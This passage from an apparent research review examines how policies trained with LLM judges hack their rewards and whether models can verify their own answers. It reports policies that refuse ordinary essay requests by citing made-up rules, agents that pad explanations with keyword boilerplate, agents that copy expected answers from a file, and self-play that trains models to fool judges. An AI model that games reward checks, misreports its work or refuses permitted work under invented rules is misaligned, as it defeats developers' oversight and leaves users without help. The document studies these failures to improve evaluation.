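If the first three are true, training steers the policy towards good work even when nobody is watching. The fourth is a backup, since a person who spots a bad reason can stop the training or correct the judge.

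### The Meta and Yale experiment

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested judges with and without reasoning in actual training. They used a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge that stood in for the true quality of a response. They used its 0-to-9 scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. They then trained policies on rewards from the smaller judges and scored the results with the gold-standard judge. If a policy's reward rose while its gold-standard score fell, it was hacking the smaller judge.

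The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores, which is called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold-standard score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's own. A judge that gives 7 where the gold-standard judge gave 9 earns 0.95. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format. Their reasoning was working that came before a bare score, rather than a critique for a reader, so the experiment tests whether reasoning protects the reward and not whether it makes the reward easier to understand.

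The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B and trained for up to 1,200 steps. All those trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking the judges. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and let gold-standard scores peak higher first, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

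Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum reward, but this time their gold-standard scores rose too, so by the experiment's own measure they were not reward hacking. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### High scores for useless answers

The researchers then read some of the outputs and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, citing a made-up rule against such essays, and added text praising the refusal. It used the same approach in all 100 outputs the researchers examined. Learning this trick probably caused the sudden rise in its scores.

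The gold-standard judge's reasoning about the essay shows how the trick worked. The judge accepted that the request was forbidden, approved of the refusal because it was clear and offered alternatives, and gave it a 9. Its instructions told it to look for outputs designed to win a high score, but it flagged none. It checked the response against rules it had taken from the response itself. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, and the judge still did not detect it.

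The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. In Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close behind o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. One of its tactics was to add requirements that its own answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's. The Qwen policies scored lower, so the extreme results come from a single starting model.

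The most likely explanation is that distillation passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its strengths. A non-reasoning judge had different weaknesses, and the gold-standard judge could detect outputs that exploited them. A reasoning judge was a closer copy, so an output that exploited its weaknesses was likely to get a high score from the gold-standard judge too. If the researchers had relied on the gold-standard scores alone, they would have reported that reasoning prevents reward hacking.

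### Distillation, length and rubrics

Liu, Yu and colleagues also varied the judges to find out what had made the difference. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement) and how well the policies trained with it performed under the gold-standard judge.

| Judge | Agreement on the test set | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
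|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, 43 tokens on average | 79.88 | worse hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, 200 tokens | 85.99 | better, but below those with 982 tokens |
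| 8B, reasoning, distilled, 982 tokens | 89.34 | high |

Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold-standard judge, were no better at training policies than judges that did not reason. Policies trained with an untrained Qwen3-4B as the reasoning judge improved only slightly.

The amount of reasoning also affected reward hacking. To train judges that reasoned less, the researchers had the gold-standard judge reason more briefly and kept only the examples where it reached the same decision. Policies learned to score well with the judge that used 43 tokens of reasoning faster than with the one that used 200, and hacked it more severely. This is some evidence that the judges' scores depended on their reasoning, because judges distilled from the same model had different effects depending on how much they wrote.

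Rubrics did not have the same effect. The gold-standard judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received the list before giving its score. Its agreement on the test set improved, but the policies still hacked it, so giving a judge criteria evidently does not ensure that it applies them.

### Accuracy on a test set and behaviour in training

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies collapsed, so a developer who chose a judge by its test score would have picked one of the worst. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed less often than either of the 14-billion-parameter judges, yet its policies earned high gold-standard scores. The version without distillation scored less than a point lower on the test set and failed completely.

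This is because a test set counts each weakness only as often as it comes up. The 738 test examples contained responses from ordinary models, which rarely refuse a harmless request and then praise the refusal. A judge fooled only by a trick that appears in one of every 10,000 test responses would be 99.99% accurate on the test, but wrong about every response from a policy that learned to use the trick every time. Wang, Tian and colleagues write in their survey of reward hacking that strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the judge's training data barely covered.

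Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, and 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone bracket. For each trick, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect in each training step:

$$E = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

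Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the policy uses the trick before training, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that the policy uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A trick that the policy uses 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

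In all 12 main runs with hacking, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. In only six was this also the trick that the judge accepted most often. The researchers tested how well each measure separated exploited from unexploited tricks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Exposure scored 0.974. The judge's ordinary accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing, because hacking tended to be more common with more accurate judges. The researchers had to plant the tricks in the policy through fine-tuning. Without this, the policy almost never used them, and no hacking appeared within 300 steps.

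In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small verifier to reason about whether an answer matched the reference. On the test set, this raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. When the verifier was used to train a policy, however, the policy began to answer with single symbols or gibberish after about 450 iterations, and its reward rose sharply while its real accuracy fell. Its best average score on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original verifier. Later tests by Lyu and colleagues help to explain this result. They found that the improved verifier accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%.

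A judge's accuracy has some effect on reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), more accurate monitors led to less reward hacking by policies that wrote code. Among idealised monitors, greater accuracy also led to better policies, but real monitors did worse than that trend would predict. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, likewise found that policies fooled judges less thoroughly when the judges were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The kind of mistake a judge makes probably matters most, though an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between kinds. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning down, whereas errors that a policy can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse.

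### A contrary result for reasoning judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared similar judges on creative writing and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. At every size, judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that only named the better story, but the judges that only named the better story trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained without judge reasoning peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained with it reached 803 and then fell to 501. Some of the reasoning judges also trained better policies partway through their own training than at the end, when they were more accurate.

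The results of the two experiments can be reconciled, because in both, policies scored well when the judge that trained them worked like the reference judge that evaluated them. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the reference judge reasoned before scoring, and the judges that had imitated its reasoning did best. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the reference judge gave direct verdicts, and so did the judges that did best. Their reasoning judges had learned by reinforcement learning alone, the same method that failed at Meta and Yale. This pattern fits the idea that a judge passes on the preferences and weaknesses of the model it learned from, and it leaves little evidence that reasoning by itself protects against reward hacking.

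Neither reference judge is a reliable measure of quality. The Meta and Yale judge rewarded useless refusals, and Raychev and colleagues' judge agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Only people reading the outputs could determine which policies wrote better stories.

### When the policy steers the reasoning

Many critiques do not determine the judge's score, which is a problem for the claim that requiring reasons prevents reward hacking. But when the score does depend on the judge's reasons, a policy can raise its score by influencing those reasons.

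*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) describes a case of reward hacking in a model trained to propose research ideas. A judge read a research question, the abstract of a real paper on it and the model's idea, then decided whether the idea matched the paper. The model learned to leave a gap where the idea should have been. While reasoning, the judge used the abstract to fill the gap, found that the resulting idea matched the abstract, and gave a reward. Each step of its reasoning led to the next, and the verdict followed from them. A judge that wrote nothing before its verdict could not have supplied the missing idea in this way.

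Huang and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness, because a verifier that reasons has to continue from the text it is judging, and a confident opening in that text can steer its reasoning. When they tested verifiers with wrong answers that began by claiming to be correct, their fine-tuned reasoning verifier accepted 35.0% of them, while two verifiers that gave direct verdicts accepted 0.2% or fewer. One of these direct verifiers also stayed reliable in training, where its rewards remained within 0.004 of an independent check by GPT-4o. The two kinds of verifier had different training, so the comparison is not quite fair. Large general-purpose models also resisted most of the tricks even though they reasoned. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers on average.

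Direct verdicts worked well here but failed in the Meta and Yale experiment, probably because the tasks were so different. Reasoning adds little when a judge only has to compare a short answer with a reference, and it gives the policy something to manipulate. An essay has no reference answer, so a judge that doesn't reason can score it only on a first impression.

A judge can also examine the substance and misjudge it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026), an account of several months of running AI systems for contract review and code assessment, describes a judge that rated a piece of software 4 out of 5 even though the code contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge had identified how the code handled errors but rated it favorably, as defensive. Asking such a judge to look more carefully would not help, because it had already found the error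 handling and evaluated it wrongly.

Asking for the reasons first did make that judge more accurate. When Wahi moved the explanation before the score, the judge exactly matched the reference scores for 51.9% of 54 software directories, up from 42.6%. Four earlier attempts to reword the rubric had not helped. This supports the idea that reasoning improves a judgement, though people had set the reference scores for only 15 of the directories and a model had set the rest.

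### Boilerplate that earns good marks

When the policy itself must give reasons, those reasons can be faked too. In one of the systems Wahi describes, an AI agent checked contracts for violations and explained each finding, and a judge decided whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. Another model rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its scores. It found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so it had the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding violations.

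The optimising model found the keywords without any hint, because adding a paragraph is much easier than getting better at reading contracts. The figures come from one practitioner, and the sets with scored explanations were small, at most 19 cases each, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers.

Whether good work is the easier route depends partly on how hard the task is. Lyu and colleagues saw hacking only on problems that the policy could seldom solve, and GRPO's formula for the advantage shows why. If the policy gives eight answers to a hard problem and only one, a trick, earns the reward, the trick gets an advantage of +2.65. If five correct answers and the trick all earn the reward on an easy problem, each gets +0.58. Training then reinforces each correct answer as strongly as the trick, and correct answers are much more common. Training is therefore most likely to teach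 a policy to cheat on hard problems, which are also where its developers most want it to improve.

How quickly a policy exploits a judge's bias also depends on whether the favoured behaviour tends to accompany good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rubric-based judge various biases and measured how many training steps a policy took to exploit them. On instruction-following tasks, the policy started to exploit a bonus for certain words after about 116 steps, but took about 478 to exploit one for praising itself. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, while self-praise was much less common in good responses. The policy probably picked up the words as a by-product of learning to do the task. In two of the eight combinations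 of bias and task, the policy never exploited the bias, so a weakness in a judge does not always lead to hacking within a given training run.

Requiring written reasons offers little protection against a judge's habit of rewarding a feature that usually accompanies good work. The judge can give sensible reasons for rewarding responses that contain the feature, and those reasons become wrong only later, once the policy has learned to produce the feature without the good work.

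### Acting on what the reasons reveal

Readable reasons are most useful when changing the text changes the behaviour. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) shows this with a method that optimises a model's written instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. Biddulph and Carroll used rewards with known flaws, including one for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. The resulting instructions often described the hack in plain language. When another model deleted those passages, hacking fell and real performance rose. Models that had learned the same hacks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning.

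A judge's critique doesn't offer the same control. The instructions told the model what to do, so deleting a line removed the behaviour. A critique only records how the judge assessed one response, so deleting a bad reason from it doesn't change how the policy or the judge behaves. The developer has to work out what went wrong and then change the judge, its instructions or the training data. The Meta and Yale researchers tried this. They knew the trick and could read the judge's reasoning, but their new instructions still did not stop it.

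Written reasons also help only if someone reads them. Some of Wahi's agents found a file containing the expected answers and copied from it, and one wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact text. The agents passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 68.1% without access to the file. A badly written test case exposed the copying, because no agent could have passed it without cheating. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit even if nobody has read the reasoning.

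Reading a judge's reasons can still reveal problems that the score hides. Anyone who saw the gold-standard judge describe an essay about personal habits as forbidden would have known that something was wrong, whereas a score of 9 looks like success. But people can read only a small sample of the reasons, so they will usually notice a trick only once it is common, when the policy has already learned it.

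### A narrower claim

On open-ended tasks, a judge that has learned from a stronger judge to reason at length can resist tricks that the stronger judge would recognise. The Meta and Yale experiment supports this, at least for judges with 4 billion parameters or more. With 1.7 billion, reasoning made the hacking less severe but didn't stop it. The broader claim, that a reward with reasons is hard to hack, is false for the judges tested so far. Policies found outputs that passed the judges' reasoning, and in some cases the reasoning helped those outputs pass.

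A better judge could still be robust, but high accuracy on a fixed set of examples would not show that it is. Salimi and colleagues replaced their judge with several models that discuss each idea, and the share of accepted ideas that experts also accepted rose from 85% to 100%. However, they had refined the system on the same 177 examples they used to measure this, and a new policy may learn tricks that don't appear in those examples. A convincing test would train a policy against the judge for a long time and have people read the outputs, since a second model may share the judge's weaknesses.

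The case for requiring reasons is strongest when they include a check that the policy can pass only by doing the task. If a judge counts the characters in a slogan or recalculates a price, and bases its score on the result, the policy gains nothing by stating that its answer is right. The protection comes from the check, so if a program can run it, the developer doesn't have to trust the judge to do it.

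## Can a model check its own answers?

Most tasks have no program that can check the result, and the cheapest substitute is the model itself. In self-verification, a model checks its own output, or output from a copy of itself, without a reference answer. If this worked, a developer could train a model on any question without labels or a second model. The approach assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

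### Checking and solving

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Finding a solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8 can take a long time, but checking that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works takes three small calculations. Graph colouring is similar. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. With 20 points and three colours, there are about 3.5 billion colourings to search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

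Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that checking an answer is easier than finding one for language models. Checking a graph colouring is easy for a procedure that goes through the connections one by one, but a model asked whether a colouring is valid may not follow that procedure. If it mostly recalls text similar to what it has seen, a problem's difficulty for a computer is a poor guide to how well the model will solve or check it.

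Even a model that does calculate is at a disadvantage when it checks its own answers, because its wrong answers are ones it already judged plausible. If it missed a word in the question while solving the problem, it may well miss it again while checking.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier's gain for a model that keeps answering until the verifier accepts. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, 94% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 34 points. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong ones, 65% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 5 points.

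Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Better solvers were not better at improving their own answers. Compared with weak solvers, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a model of the same family, and slightly less likely to accept one from another family. Checking helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles, which fits the original idea that some solutions are easy to check.

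### Self-correction in 2023 and 2024

Early reports that models could find and fix their own mistakes were too optimistic. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

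| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of review | With the correct answer deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column follows the procedure of earlier, more optimistic studies, in which the model revised only wrong answers and so could never change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, this procedure also gives the model a large hint, because a model that learns its choice was wrong can rule out that option. Without the hint, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

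Self-correction also appeared to work on a constrained writing task, where it raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the gain came from instructions that were in the review prompt and missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

Stechly and colleagues let GPT-4 criticise and revise its work for up to 15 rounds on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning problems. In almost every case the results got worse, largely because GPT-4 rejected many of its own valid solutions. When a reliable program checked the answers instead, results improved a lot, and the amount of detail in its feedback made little difference. Repeating the original question, with no critique, until the program accepted an answer kept most of the improvement.

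These findings come from older models. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of newer open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. Inserted errors are easier to correct than a model's own, since the model might never have made them. But newer models also check their own work without prompting. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This may be why a further round of self-checking added so little for the newer models.

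### Training a model to check

Developers can train a model to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One version earned its reward for solving problems, and the other only for saying correctly whether its own solutions were right. All versions then judged solutions by another model, with these percentages of correct verdicts:

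| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers, but their results support this only for the two smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model improved at checking almost as much when trained to solve as when trained to check. More surprisingly, models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve (38.4% compared with 38.9% at the largest size), using about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, at 40.3%.

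This training still depended on outside knowledge, because a program compared every solution with a reference answer to decide whether to reward the model's verdict. The result shows that small models can learn to check answers better, but not that they can learn to do so from their own verdicts.

A model that learns to solve problems and check its own answers together can get worse at checking as it gets better at solving. During reinforcement learning, the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* rose from 39.1% to 49.6%, but the share of its wrong final answers that it marked as wrong fell from 98.3% to 65.4%. Part of the reward for reasoning came from the model's own verdicts on its steps, and without that part the share fell only to 80.3%. The model did get better at identifying wrong intermediate steps, as judged by GPT-5.

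### Training on a model's own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested training in which the model's own verdict is the only source of reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each training question four times and judged its own answers without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This is a form of self-play, in which one model produces both the attempts and the feedback. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the model nor the training used its results.

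The questions came from GSM8K, most of which Qwen3 can solve. To get more errors to study, Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning by asking for short structured answers, and about four in five were wrong. After two rounds of training, the model accepted 93.8% of its answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The acceptance rate follows from three quantities. A share $a$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of those, the true-positive rate. The remaining share, $1-a$, is wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of those, the false-positive rate. Adding the two groups gives

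$$p = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

At the start, $a$ was 0.209, TPR 0.964 and FPR 0.651:

$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

So 72% of the answers the model accepted were wrong before training began. The judge already accepted nearly all right answers, so accepting more of them could raise the reward only slightly. Raising $a$ would have required the model to get better at mathematics. Training instead raised the false-positive rate, to 0.906 in the run Zhou analysed most closely.

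Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap between how often the judge accepts and how often the answers are right:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \le 1-a$$

The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because the judge's worst possible result is to accept all of them. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, the largest possible gap was 0.791, and the gap after training was 0.735.

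The original judge, frozen before training, also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The new wrong answers were shorter and tidier but still contained faulty arithmetic. When Zhou repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the problem came from the judge's reward, not the training method. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, hacking appeared in only three of five runs.

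The main result looks worse than it would in ordinary use because the model's reasoning was suppressed. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason normally, it started at 83.6% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.086. The gap was smaller because the policy made fewer mistakes. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

A policy that reasons normally on problems near the limit of its ability may be just as exposed. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write programs with normal reasoning and then judge them itself. About 30% of the programs were correct, but the judge's acceptance rate was 27.5 points higher, even before any training. Letting the judge choose among 16 programs for each problem widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

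### Why three judges were not much better than one

A developer might hope that judges from different companies would catch each other's mistakes. Zhou had Llama and Gemma models judge the same answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. These are the shares of wrong answers accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
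| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three together | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, the share of wrong answers that all three accept would be the product of their individual acceptance rates, which is 24% before self-play and 47% after it. The actual shares are higher, so the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Even the 47% is high, because two of the judges rejected hardly any wrong answers after self-play. Llama, the strictest, accepted 56.8% alone, and adding the other two judges lowered that by less than two points.

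The training made Llama and Gemma easier to fool, even though neither took part in it. Zhou attributes this to all three judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, self-play, which makes wrong answers more plausible, also makes them more likely to pass each judge and therefore any vote among the three, whether it requires a majority or unanimity. The argument assumes that none of the judges works out the answer independently.

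Using the three judges as the training reward did not help either. The policy learned to satisfy all of them, and the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. The false-positive rate of a larger Qwen judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### Committing to an answer first

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman and examines whether earlier scores anchor model judges. When a judge reads a proposed solution, the solution can act as the anchor.

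Telling the judge to be careful was not enough. Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if it was uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That rate fell to 1.2% when the judge, which could still see the proposed answer, first had to write "My answer:" followed by its own result. The proposed answer passed only if the two matched. Hiding the proposed answer altogether gave about the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites similar cases where instructions to ignore an anchor failed, and for that reason also changes the system's structure instead of its prompt.

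An example from Wang's experiments shows why this works. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters, asked only whether the answer was correct, gave it a reward of 0.82 out of 1. If that judge had to write its own total first, it would accept 31 only if it had also arrived at 31. It would reject the answer if it wrote 41, or if it made a different mistake and wrote 36.

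This gives a second bound. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, which cannot happen more often than it makes any mistake:

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07. The measured 0.012 is lower still because most of its mistakes differed from the policy's. The bound also works as a test of independence. A judge that can solve 93% of the problems and accepts 71.9% of wrong answers must be relying on the answer in front of it.

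Zhou attributes the improvement to independence from the proposed answer, but the two procedures also differed in other ways. Under the committed procedure, an exact match decided the verdict, whereas the ordinary judge chose its own score. The ordinary judge was also prompted to write a short record with the score before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the score. In the repetition with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the Qwen judge that solved the problems could write 2,048 and had its reasoning switched on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working through the problem, rather than from independence. Either explanation supports having the judge solve the problem separately before grading, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it did so.

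A more serious limit is that the judge in Zhou's main experiment had an advantage that a model checking its own best reasoning would not have. The judge and the policy were the same model, but the policy had to answer without reasoning and solved 20% of the problems, while the judge could solve 93%. If a policy that already reasons as well as it can solves 20% of a set of hard problems and then judges its answers by solving the problems again, $s$ is also about 0.2, and the bound allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.8. The actual rate would be lower if the model made a different mistake each time, but a model that misunderstands a problem tends to repeat the misunderstanding.

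The programming experiment supports the same conclusion. The judge committed to a sketch of its own solution before judging. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, this reduced the gap for the best of 16 programs from 0.378 to 0.227. For one with 1.7 billion, it increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

When Zhou used the committed verdict as the reward for self-play, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policy had no false acceptances to exploit. But the policy's accuracy stayed about the same. A reliable judge prevents training from rewarding wrong answers, but the policy still has to find better ones to improve.

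### Separate judges without written reasons

Wang used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve GSM8K problems, with separate judges that stayed fixed throughout. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from four model series. Each judge read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no, and the reward came from the probabilities of those two words. The judges wrote no critiques, so the experiment shows how judges behave when they give no reasons. It also shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

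Averaged over runs, accuracy on 200 held-out problems did not rise by more than 0.04 for any of 12 combinations of policy and judge. Five of the combinations appear below, with a control that used the correct answers as the reward. Hacking depth is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted late in training, counting only answers it would have rejected at first.

| Reward from | Policy | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Answers the judge accepted | Hacking depth |
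|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | 0.41 |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | 61% to 65% | no judge | no judge |

The second row is the closest to self-verification, since the judge and policy are the same size and from the same series. The policy's accuracy fell by 18 points, while the judge came to accept almost everything.

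The control matters because a policy can also fail to improve for reasons unrelated to its judge. On a larger set of 500 problems, the control, which used correct answers, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 0.054, so the training could work and the judges' rewards limited that policy's progress. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 in the control, which is within the margin of error, so its lack of progress with the judges is only weak evidence about the judges.

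Wang measured a judge's accuracy before training as the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. This measure's correlation with hacking depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is wide, and the data cover only twelve combinations, which share judges and policies. A judge's size also matters within a model series but is a poor guide across series. For the smaller policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had hacking depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

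A developer who followed only the training curves could have missed this. The share of right answers during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations, but in the four that Wang examined, the policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more consistently. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, for instance, the accuracy of the smaller policy's randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points, while that of its most likely answers rose by only 0.4 points.

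Wang's results also qualify the finding that wrong answers fool judges of every kind. Answers from a policy trained against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters, and answers from policies trained against the stronger Qwen judges fooled the Llama judge only partly. A second judge from another family may therefore help more than Zhou's three-judge test suggests, at least when the policy has trained against a weak judge.

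Both experiments used small models and mostly school mathematics problems. Stronger judges would make fewer mistakes on these problems, but developers use strong models to train policies on harder ones. Neither experiment can show whether a judge stays ahead of its policy on those harder problems.

### Essays and advice

Having a judge model commit to its own answer before grading another works for mathematics because the two final answers either match or differ. Two good essays rarely match, so a model judging essays needs to commit to something other than its own essay.

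A judge model could write its own essay and use that as a reference. References do help on open-ended tasks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 judges on five sets of comparisons and found that a reference written by GPT-4o gave the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, and raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Most of those judges, though, had a reference from a model stronger than themselves. A judge that relies on its own answer takes on that answer's faults. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks and found that how well a model answered was usually a weak guide to how well it judged, but the two became closely linked when the model used its own answer as the reference. This method therefore suits strong models better than weak ones. When judging an essay, a model may also mark down a good argument because it would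 have made a different one.

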